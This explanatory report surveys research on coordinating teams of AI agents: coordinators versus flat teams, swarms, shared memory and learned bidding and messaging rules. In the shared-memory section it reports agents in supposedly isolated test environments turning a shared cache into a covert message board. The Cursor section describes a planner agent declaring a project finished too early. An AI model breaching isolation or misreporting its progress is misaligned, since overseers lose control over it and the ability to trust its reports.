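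Self-interest alone doesn't explain why the agents drained the reserve. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested players would keep it healthy if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, but would drain it about as badly as the models did if they valued each round 10% less. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, though they may instead have planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve refills. More reasoning effort helped Gemini a great deal but made no significant difference to the other two models. All three were small or mid-range, so stronger models might do better.

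Agents that try to predict each other can deplete a shared resource sooner. *Theory of Scene* ran GovSim without communication, using copies of a Qwen model. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted 3.2 of the twelve rounds on average. When a method had each agent infer the others' intentions, it lasted two. An agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, and its copies expect the same of it. Another method, which had agents derive a division of the work, kept the resource going for 10.2 rounds.

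That method succeeds partly because its designers wrote the main idea into the instructions, which tell agents to check whether what one takes is lost to the rest and, if so, to divide the resource into shares. Without the step of checking whether they were competing for the same pool, agents tended to divide the whole stock rather than the amount it could regrow, and the stock lasted seven rounds. Good results in Johnson's level 1 also came from a rule that someone had worked out beforehand, but here the agents had to calculate the shares themselves.

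Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim drafted laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could fine an agent for catching too much, move fish from one agent to another or remove a member from the group. In the hardest setting, the fishery could not feed all five. Agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing someone, then almost always voted them down. Rejecting these laws is a failure if the only aim is to preserve the fishery, but many people would also refuse to expel someone who had done nothing wrong.

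## Do teams of AI agents work better with or without a coordinator?

Agents that share a goal have no reason to take more than their share, but they can still do the same job twice, or leave one undone because each expects another to do it. A coordinator, one agent that divides and assigns the work, can prevent both problems, but coordinating takes time, and dividing the work badly hurts the whole team. Experiments with AI teams have produced mixed results on whether a coordinator is worth having, mainly because researchers gave the teams very different kinds of work.

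### Assigned roles, fixed turns and free choice

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina had groups of agents write answers to invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to stricter computer security. She compared four main protocols, first with eight copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

| Protocol | How an agent gets its role | What it sees before starting | Score |
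|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed turns | Chooses one, or sits out | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns it | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | Announces a role, then decides | The roles the others announced | 0.510 |
| Independent choice | Chooses at the same moment as the others | Roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

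Another language model gave each answer separate grades from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. Fixed turns scored about 1.3 points out of 16 higher than the coordinator and about 3.5 points higher than independent choice.

The independent agents could look up past roles but not what the others were currently choosing, so they duplicated one another's choices. Having agents act in a fixed order prevents this, because each agent sees different work when its turn comes.

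In a larger comparison, 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with fixed turns and 0.767 with a coordinator on problems with several dependent phases. The gap was similar for DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 with fixed turns and 0.738 with a coordinator) and GLM-5 (0.800 and 0.713).

However, the two protocols differ in what agents can see as well as in who chooses the roles. Under the coordinator, the agents work in parallel and never see one another's results. With fixed turns, the last of 16 agents can read 15 finished contributions. Dochkina attributes the better results of fixed turns to this visible work. A coordinator that read each contribution before assigning the next role might do just as well, but none of the four protocols works that way. Taking turns is also slower. If every agent needs two minutes, 16 agents in a row take 32 minutes, while a coordinator and 15 parallel workers take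 about four.

The grading is another weakness. Dochkina acknowledges that language models may give wordy answers higher scores, which could favor a text that many agents have extended one after another. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so a high score shows only that a model rated the text well.

Dochkina also compared agents that organized themselves freely with agents in fixed roles. Self-organizing raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered the weaker GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. She concludes that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. But GLM-5 had done better when its agents chose their own roles one after another than when they followed a coordinator, so the lack of any order probably hurt it more than the choice of roles did. She suggests that strong models sit out at the right times, and Sonnet sat out 8.6% of the time compared with 0.8%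 for GLM-5. Elsewhere she writes that weaker models sit out too often, which doesn't fit GLM-5's 0.8%.

### Tasks that teams do worse than one agent

Teams look less effective on tasks with right answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computing. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In decentralized teams, agents debated until they agreed. In centralized teams, a coordinator split up the task, checked the results and combined them.

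| Task | One agent | Independent team | Debating team | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

The percentages are average success rates. On a sixth task, which involved using a computer's command line, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, independent teams 35%, and teams with a coordinator 28%.

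Dividing the work can backfire, as it did in a Minecraft crafting task. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, and the messages about them used up the budget.

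Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time and tends to cover each thinly. The team with a coordinator did best, but it beat the debating team by only two percentage points, so most of the gain over a single agent came from using several agents.

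Some of the other gaps are also small. For bug fixing, each combination of model and arrangement was tested on only 20 problems, so its result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The gaps for crafting and finance are much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Kim and colleagues also report that when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to worsen results, because there is little room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. This makes sense, but chance could produce part of the pattern. A single agent that scores unusually low on 20 problems may just have been unlucky, and a team tested afterwards would look better even if teamwork had no effect. The debating teams doing office work were an exception, improving on a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time.

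The small token budget limits how far these results apply. An average trial used 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words, for the whole team, so each message to another agent uses a significant share of the total. Companies usually run large teams to use far more computing power than one agent could, and the experiment deliberately excludes that advantage.

### How mistakes spread

In this experiment, an independent team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, a debating team by 7.8 and a team with a coordinator by 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the records of what agents wrote. The difference in final results was far smaller. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks on average and single agents at 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features, such as how efficiently each team worked,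 error amplification no longer helped to predict success.

Agents lost track of facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in debating teams and 8.3% under a coordinator. Contradictions were also most common in independent teams and least common under a coordinator. Debate therefore achieved much of what a coordinator's checks did. Combining a coordinator with direct talk between workers did not help. These teams misunderstood messages or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator.

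The independent agents were at a disadvantage because nothing in the set-up compared their answers. Even a majority vote might have caught some errors. The results therefore strongly support checking work before combining it, but they are weaker evidence that a coordinator has to do the checking.

### How large can a team grow?

Debate takes much more computation as a team grows. If each of 128 agents reads a message from every other agent, the team processes 128 × 127 = 16,256 messages per round. If each agent instead searches a shared store and reads the ten most useful messages, the total is 1,280.

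*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests a system of this kind. Agents post their findings to the store, and a search returns a limited number of messages, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them. With equal computing power, the system did better than debating teams, a team with a coordinator, agents that didn't communicate, and the shared record that Mao and colleagues proposed. It kept improving as the team grew, up to 128 agents, and could keep working when some agents dropped out partway through a task.

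This suggests that Kim and colleagues' earlier warning against teams of more than three or four agents was too general. They estimated that a team of ten needs about 157 turns to finish a task that takes a single agent seven, and concluded that larger teams have too little budget left for reasoning. But they based the estimate on average results for arrangements that differ in structure as well as size. When they varied the size directly, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The limit seems to depend on how much each agent must read, which a designer can change.

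The model and the task also matter. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a team helps only if its model is fairly capable, and that the best number of agents depends on the type of task. They attribute the losses in larger teams more to coordination overhead than to the difficulty of handling long texts. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that structured communication keeps this overhead down.

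But even free communication can't make copies of a model into independent minds. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. A standard formula shows why the number can be small. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, then averaging the estimates of ten agents is worth as much as averaging

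10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. In such a team, a different model or a different source of information would add more than another hundred copies.

### Two swarms without assigned tasks

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a task that divides easily. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new, but nobody assigned the searches. This swarm, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21.

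The swarm had two advantages in this comparison. It used 27 million tokens, about four times as many as the independent agents' 6.5 million, and it could search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the core. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token.

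Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Assigned searches covered places that the swarm skipped. The swarm could move to wherever flaws were easiest to find, and its agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Using both methods would probably find the most flaws.

One agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't hinder another agent's search, but when agents build one program together, a change by one can break another's work. Anthropic tested this by giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a browser-based fantasy game. It told some swarms only to form teams and work together. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. In a third version, one agent was the "CEO" and assigned work to the others.

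These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing screens and a pace that no human player could follow. This is weak evidence against using a coordinator. If a model is bad at judging games, a CEO running on the same model is too, and a coordinator can't show much advantage when every version fails.

The model's generation mattered far more to how agents worked together. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code, then merge it into the main version once it fits. Swarms of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and agents then abandoned them. Agents running the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both merged their changes and worked extensively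 on files other agents had written.

A high merge rate can therefore hide a lack of cooperation. Working in separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, but a game's combat, map and story have to fit together, and agents that never touch one another's code will struggle to make them fit.

### A flat team that failed and one that worked

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried a team of agents without a coordinator and dropped it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal status that used one shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

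Cursor then removed the lock and instead rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but with no one in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe improvements. No agent took responsibility for making the whole program work.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes two designs that Cursor tried next. In the first, one agent planned everything in advance and another managed the workers, but the plan was too rigid and the slowest worker held up the rest. In the second, a single agent did both the planning and the managing. It had to explore, plan, assign, review and merge, and it began to stop at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early.

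In the design that Cursor kept, a main planner divides the project into tasks and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker takes a task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a report that includes any concerns. Workers never communicate with one another. Several hundred agents used this design to build much of a web browser in a week, adding about 1,000 sets of changes an hour at the peak.

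Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it and could resolve conflicts themselves. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin reports that allowing a low, steady rate of errors worked better, as long as an agent cleaned up the code before release. So the successful team had central planning but largely decentralized merging.

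A team without a coordinator did much better at Anthropic. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent usually picked the next obvious problem. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who called the result a "competent textbook implementation".

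These agents also used locks, but each task had its own. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Agents didn't have to queue for a single shared file, which probably explains part of the difference from Cursor. Carlini also had many tests. Each failing test was a separate task with a clear sign of success, so agents could see what was left to do without anyone planning it.

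The team stalled when it tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was effectively one giant test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and only a random selection with the agents' own. If the kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection. Different agents got different selections and found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again without a coordinator.

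Carlini did a coordinator's work in advance by finding a way to divide the problem. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. His team's results suggest that a flat organization can build something large when a person has already supplied good tests and the design is well known. Cursor's agents didn't have both, so they had to decide what to build as well as how to build it.

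### Planners that don't know about each other

Planners can also fail to coordinate with each other. In July 2026 Cursor had its old swarm and a new one rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both swarms had planners and workers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, two planners would sometimes build the same part in different places and in different ways without knowing it. Cursor called this "split-brain design".

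In the new swarm, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents and linked the code to them. A neutral agent settled conflicts between changes. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm produced over 70,000 conflicts in two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. In the old swarm, 1,173 agents clashed over a single file. Cursor reports that it had to pause the old swarm's run, while the new swarm passed 80% of the tests within four hours. All versions of the new swarm eventually passed every test.

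Cursor changed several things at once, including its system for storing code, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the shared documents. The company also sells such tools and was testing its own product. Still, conflicts fell from 70,000 to under 1,000, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and Cursor didn't change whether the team had planners.

### Ten thousand mathematicians that mostly work alone

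OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem could talk freely within their groups but seldom did. OpenAI reports that they wrote about 130 billion tokens, which works out to one message for every 48,000 tokens. A whole team in an average trial by Kim and colleagues wrote only a tenth of those 48,000 tokens. When agents do so much work between messages, coordination takes up a much smaller share of the token budget.

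Direction from OpenAI's staff seems to have mattered most in choosing what to work on. Nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem, on fluids without viscosity. This success persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they moved agents to that problem and gave them the new solution as a starting point. An agent working on something else would have had little reason to switch on its own. But OpenAI ran no comparable group without this guidance, so its value is uncertain.

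### Do groups use what each member knows?

A group can hold all the facts it needs and still decide wrongly. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Every agent therefore sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, although the group as a whole knows four points for Ben. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

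Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investments and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but the groups failed to pool it.

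This result may not show that a coordinator would help, because the researchers gave the single agent every fact, while a coordinator would depend on what the other agents chose to report. An agent that doesn't mention Ben in a discussion may also leave him out of its report. Asking each agent to list everything it knows before anyone states a preference might help more than putting one agent in charge. The reports that Cursor's workers send to their planners serve a similar purpose, since they include the workers' concerns and unexpected findings.

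### Dependence, visibility and ability

Whether a team of agents works better with a coordinator probably depends most on how much the parts of the job affect one another. Agents fixing unrelated bugs need only a way to claim them. At the other extreme, the steps of crafting a wall are so closely linked that a single agent should do them all. A web browser is in between, because hundreds of agents can work on it at once, but somebody has to make sure the parts fit together. A planner is a natural choice for this role, but it doesn't necessarily need to approve every change.

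A coordinator also partly makes up for agents' limited view of each other's work. If finished work is easy to find and read, agents can notice gaps and fill them without instructions. That is realistic for 16 contributions to a business plan but much harder for a million lines of code. When there are several coordinators, they also have a limited view of each other's work, as Cursor's planners did until they shared their designs.

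More capable models do better when left to organize themselves, as Sonnet 5 did with shared code and Mythos 5 did with hidden facts. But they can also do more alone, which leaves less for any team to add. Cursor gave up on its flat team while using models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that result may not hold for newer ones. A fair test would give the same current model the same large project and budget, once with planners and once without.

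It is also unclear whether a team should put its best model in charge. In web searches, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Cursor found that cheaper workers were enough when a strong model did the planning. Using Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5 to write the code cost $1,339, compared with $5,153 for using Opus throughout, and both versions passed every test. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Composer isn't a weak worker despite its low price, and its benchmark scores are close to those of much more expensive models.

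Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, trained a program to choose, for each task, which agents take part and which of them exchange information. On short problems with a small model, the teams it chose did about 8% better than other adaptive teams and used 43% fewer tokens.

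## Can AI agents learn local rules that make the whole group work well?

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best rules for agents that act separately can be intractable for a designer. Agents may still arrive at good rules in another way. Ants evolved theirs, and computer scientists have tried to train AI agents to learn them.

### Traces in a shared environment

Argentine ants connect their nests by short trails, although no ant compares two routes. Each ant leaves drops of an attractive chemical, a pheromone, as it walks. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that the trail on a long route evaporates first because the route takes longer to cross and so gets fewer passes. This leaves the ants with the shorter routes. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* describes the pheromone as a memory for the whole colony, though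 single ants can't remember what they did themselves.

Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination in which one animal's action leaves a trace in the environment that prompts another animal's next action. Grassé coined it to describe termite building. Termites decide where to drop a pellet of soil partly by what they find at the spot. According to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, researchers still disagree about which cue they respond to.

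Software agents leave traces too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples. Carlini's agents used files in the same way, to claim parts of their compiler.

AI agents can use one another's notes without being told that other agents exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. The instructions described this store as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents held halves of one problem. One had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other those of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither was given the other's number. The experiment was built separately in two versions. When all four agents shared one store, both agents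 found the answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. They never found it when each agent had a private store.

The agents' success depended on an ordinary instruction to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell from 50 out of 50 to 1. The agents still looked at the store once at the start, but it was empty then. The task also named the halves C_A and C_B, and agents used those names as labels, which made the notes easy to recognize. Notes in a real shared folder would be harder to interpret.

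Traces can also connect agents that should be separate. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a METR investigation of agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments. In July 2026, the agents turned a shared software cache into a message board, and METR counted about 1,200 agents on it.

### Training together, acting apart

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more than usual. When several agents share one reward, it is hard to tell whose actions earned it. A common solution is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a program uses what all the agents observed and did to evaluate each agent's choices. After training, the program is no longer used, and each agent acts only on what it observes itself.

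*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) mentions several methods from this tradition. COMA, from 2018, compares an agent's action with its alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed, much like a difference reward. VDN, from the same year, learns to express the group's value as a sum of numbers, one per agent. When every agent maximizes its own number, together they also maximize the group's total.

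Some tasks don't fit such a sum. Suppose two vans each choose one of two slots, and the group earns 1 if they choose different slots and 0 if they choose the same one. If the value of each arrangement were a sum of separate numbers for the two vans, the two arrangements with different slots would have the same total value as the two with matching slots, because both totals would add up the same four numbers, one for each van in each slot. But the actual totals are 2 and 0. For this task, the agents need some way to take account of each other.

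### Bidding for the next turn

Xu and colleagues let agents learn local rules through an auction. They call their method market-based post-training. Post-training is further training of a model that already has general abilities. In their main test, three agents share control of one Minecraft player and have 120 turns to make an iron pickaxe from nothing. The Logger can only gather wood and similar things, the Miner can only dig and explore, and the Smith can only craft, equip and smelt.

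Each turn, every agent observes the situation and bids between 0 and 1. The highest bidder acts, with ties broken at random. The bid is the share of its income that the agent passes back to the agent that acted before it. For example, a Smith who finds enough wood for a crafting table bids high, and the Logger who gathered the wood gets part of what the Smith earns.

The program calculates the payments at the end, starting from the last turn. If r is the reward at a turn, b the winning bid and v the value that reaches the agent acting then,

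v(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) · v(t+1)

credit kept at turn t = (1 − b(t)) · v(t)

Suppose three agents act in turn with winning bids of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and the group earns a reward of 10 at the end.

| Turn | Bid | Value that reaches the agent | Agent keeps | Agent passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody acted before the first agent, so the program discards the last 2. The credit is only a training signal. Each agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned it more than its own average. (The agents in the experiments could bid only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so the bids of 0.5 are for illustration.)

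If agents also learned to bid to maximize their own credit, they would try to make the lowest bid that would win. The second agent would have kept 2 instead of 1 with a bid of 0.6, as long as that still won. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training the bids on the group's reward. They take a turn that two agents competed for, restore the game to that moment, and make the winner bid again until it loses. The runner-up acts instead, and the game continues to the end. If the group earns more this way, the original winner learns to prefer the lower bid in that situation. If the group earns less, the original winner learns to prefer the higher bid. They run four rounds of training on actions for every round on bids.

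Actions receive much less credit for rewards that come many turns later. With bids of at most 0.8, an agent's action receives no more than about 1% of a reward that comes 20 turns later. An agent that gathers wood near the start therefore learns almost nothing from the finished pickaxe. It learns instead from the points that the designers attached to each step, such as 1 for a log, 20 for a stone pickaxe and 30 for the iron one. Much of the coordination therefore comes from the designers' recipe, which is worth 140 points in total.

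### What the auction adds

Xu and colleagues compared the team with a single agent that could do everything, built on the same kind of model and trained with the same amount of computing. They also tried the method on robots that follow route directions and on research questions. In the robot task, one agent turns, one moves forward and one decides when to stop. In the research task, separate agents search, open pages and find text in them. They measured the results on game worlds, routes and questions that did not appear in training.

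| Task | Single trained agent | Three bidding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting (average points out of 140) | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation (average reward) | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research questions (correct answers) | 9.0% | 21.0% |

The team roughly doubled the single agent's result on all three tasks, but none of the results was high. The team averaged 41.5 points, and an iron pickaxe requires nearly all of the 140 points, so the team could have made one in at most about three games out of ten.

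The gain probably doesn't come only from the team having three models to the single agent's one, because the same three models reached only about 15 points when they trained while taking turns in a fixed order, compared with about 42 for the bidding team. That is a rather weak comparison, since a fixed order gives the Smith every third turn even when there is nothing to craft. A better test kept the auction but replaced the bids with random numbers when dividing the credit. The team then reached about 31 points, so it matters that the bids carry information about who helped.

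After training, Xu and colleagues kept the agents' learned actions and changed only how the team chose who went next. Bidding scored 41.5, Graph-of-Agents 25.4, taking turns 23.8 and AgentNet 20.9. The gap between bidding and Graph-of-Agents is a little over twice its statistical uncertainty, assuming the two sets of games are independent. The comparison also favours bidding because the agents had trained only with that method.

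Training either skill raised the team's score. The team scored 15.4 with untrained bids and actions, 21.5 with only the bids trained, and 27.2 with only the actions trained. Before training, the Logger took about 80% of the turns even late in the game, when the team needed stone and iron. After training, it took about 45% and the Miner about 40%.

Adding more copies of each agent also improved results without further training. Increasing the team from three agents to twelve raised the share of game worlds in which at least one of three attempts produced a stone pickaxe from 69% to 94%. The larger team also did better when each agent was unavailable 90% of the time, averaging about 33 points compared with 19 for the team of three. Part of this advantage comes from having spare copies of each agent. If agents drop out independently, at least one of four Smiths is available 34% of the time,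 compared with 10% for a lone Smith.

The method requires going back and trying the other choice. A game can be restored to an earlier turn, but an agent can't go back after it has sent an email or bought a ticket. The agents also act one at a time, and the auction prevents clashes like the one between two vans at a loading bay, so these results provide little evidence about agents that must all act at once.

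### One rule for every agent

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a single rule for many agents acting at the same time and gives each agent a copy. An agent sees its own part of the task, short messages from a few neighbours, and the conclusion it is currently committed to, if any. From these, the rule picks an action, an optional message to neighbours, and whether to adopt, keep or drop a commitment. Agents have no names or roles and don't know how large the group is. Their messages record how new a claim is and how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts it, and expire after a few rounds.

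To train the rule, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide what one agent should do in each of 6,912 situations, seen from that agent's viewpoint. They then trained a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, to imitate these decisions. They also trained it to make the same decision after they shuffled the order and labels of an agent's neighbours, and to predict the messages around an agent one round later. With both additions, the model's decisions stayed the same after a shuffle 95% of the time, up from 72% with imitation alone.

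The main test of group size used 30 tasks in which each agent holds one piece of the data and can contact only a few others. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agents | Easiest tasks | Middle | Hardest tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
| 32 | 91.8 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| 64 | 87.6 | 69.9 | 17.1 | 58.2 |

With 64 agents, the best rival method solved 43.7% and a similar hand-written rule solved 15.0%. The learned rule holds up much better than these alternatives, but on the hardest tasks it breaks down between 32 and 64 agents. One likely reason is that each agent exchanged only about eight messages regardless of the group's size, too few to carry much information about 63 other pieces of data.

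Zou and colleagues also doubled the group from 64 agents to 128 without retraining, and the success rate fell from 68.5% to 56.8%. However, their main test had given a success rate of only 58.2% for 64 agents. The two results for 64 agents differ by almost as much as the drop after doubling, so the true effect of doubling is uncertain. The hand-written rule's success rate fell by nearly half when the group doubled.

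Agents that stick to an agreement need to notice when it has become wrong. Zou and colleagues tested this by changing the facts after a group had committed. In a chase, for example, they moved the target, and only the agents close enough to see it could find out. A group counted as recovered if it dropped the old commitment and formed a new one based on the new evidence. Groups using the fully trained rule recovered in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for groups trained by imitation alone. The true gain could be between 2 and 15 percentage points.

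Much of this flexibility comes from the software around the rule, which the researchers wrote by hand. With all of this software, groups recovered in 36 of 40 trials. When Zou and colleagues removed either the handling of conflicting evidence or the option to reverse a commitment, groups recovered in none. Training still matters, since groups using the same small model without training recovered in 23 of 40 trials with the full software. Groups using GPT-4o, the teacher model, recovered in 38.

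The hand-written part also has a weakness, because it doesn't check whether neighbours got their information from the same source. In the chase and similar tasks, agents may commit to a claim when messages from at least two neighbours support it strongly enough and nothing contradicts it. One mistaken sighting that reaches an agent by two routes can therefore look like confirmation.

### Saying what would change the decision

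MIT's Ripple Effect Protocol, which Chopra used in his fishing experiment, sets the form of the messages agents send each other, without training the agents. Each agent tells its neighbours what it has decided and how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a shop might order 120 cases of beer and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by another 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. A supplier who sees only the order can't tell a brief rush from a lasting increase in demand.

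After each round, a program running alongside each agent turns statements from that agent's neighbours into a few numbers, such as a target stock level, which the agent uses in its next decision. If all the agents have to agree on something, such as a meeting time, the last step is to take the median of their proposals.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* compares this with agents that send each other their decisions and reasons in ordinary language. One test was the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and the orders from the next firm down the line. Deliveries take time, so each firm orders a little extra to be safe, and its supplier mistakes the extra for real demand. In Chopra's example, customers buy 10% more and the factory's orders jump by 200%.

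When customer demand doubled in the fourth round, agents with ordinary messages took more than ten rounds to settle and spent $7,300. Agents with conditional statements settled in three or four rounds and spent $4,251. Chopra puts the cost under a fully informed central controller at $2,619. If all three figures come from the same set-up, conditional statements closed about two thirds of the cost gap between ordinary messages and central control without giving any agent full information.

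In another test, 20 agents with different budgets and free evenings tried to agree on a trip to the cinema. Between 70% and 75% of them agreed under the protocol, even when many pairs had no direct contact. With ordinary messages, agreement never exceeded 35%.

The fishing results are more mixed. When twelve companies fished for eight seasons, the protocol kept the stock above its survival threshold for two more seasons, but the stock still collapsed. In Chopra's later run with six agents, the stock recovered.

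The 2025 tests used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and ran each set-up three to five times. A model that better predicts what others will do might get more from ordinary messages, so the advantage could be smaller today. It could also persist, because even a capable supplier can't deduce a fact about the shop that nobody has mentioned.

### What stays central

None of these systems has a central controller while it is running, but each still has parts that belong to the whole group or to its designer.

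| Method | Each agent decides | What stays central |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based post-training | Its bid, and its action if it wins | The reward, the replays used in training, and the comparison of bids |
| Waggle | Its action, messages and commitments | The teacher, the training, and the rules for checking and expiring messages |
| Ripple Effect Protocol | Its action and its conditional statement | The message format, the numbers that statements can change, and sometimes a median of all proposals |

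The central parts that run during a task are fairly simple. Comparing three bids takes no knowledge of Minecraft, and any agent could do it. But the whole team stops if none of them does, so an auction needs a backup, as a planner would.

The reward matters far more, because market-based training pushes bids and actions towards whatever the designers chose to measure. If they had rewarded only wood, the agents would presumably have learned to let the Logger go first. This is central optimization, though it happens before the agents start work, and it can go wrong in the same way as an order to grow as much rice as possible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried tasks where success is subjective or hard to measure.

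Waggle's rule depends less on a single score, but it can hardly capture more about coordination than GPT-4o showed in those 6,912 situations. The rule did carry over to unfamiliar problems. On network puzzles not used in training, groups using it solved 61%, compared with 55% for groups using the hand-written rule.

### How the farmers' trial and error differed

An earlier system by several of the same Harvard researchers is closer to the way farmers' rules developed. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) also had agents bid for turns and pay the previous winner, but they never changed the model. Each agent is a set of written instructions with a fixed bid and some money. It pays a small rent and earns from its turns. Altered versions replace agents that run out of money, while rich agents stay and produce slightly changed copies. A new agent's bid is set just above the highest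 competing bid, which guarantees it at least one turn.

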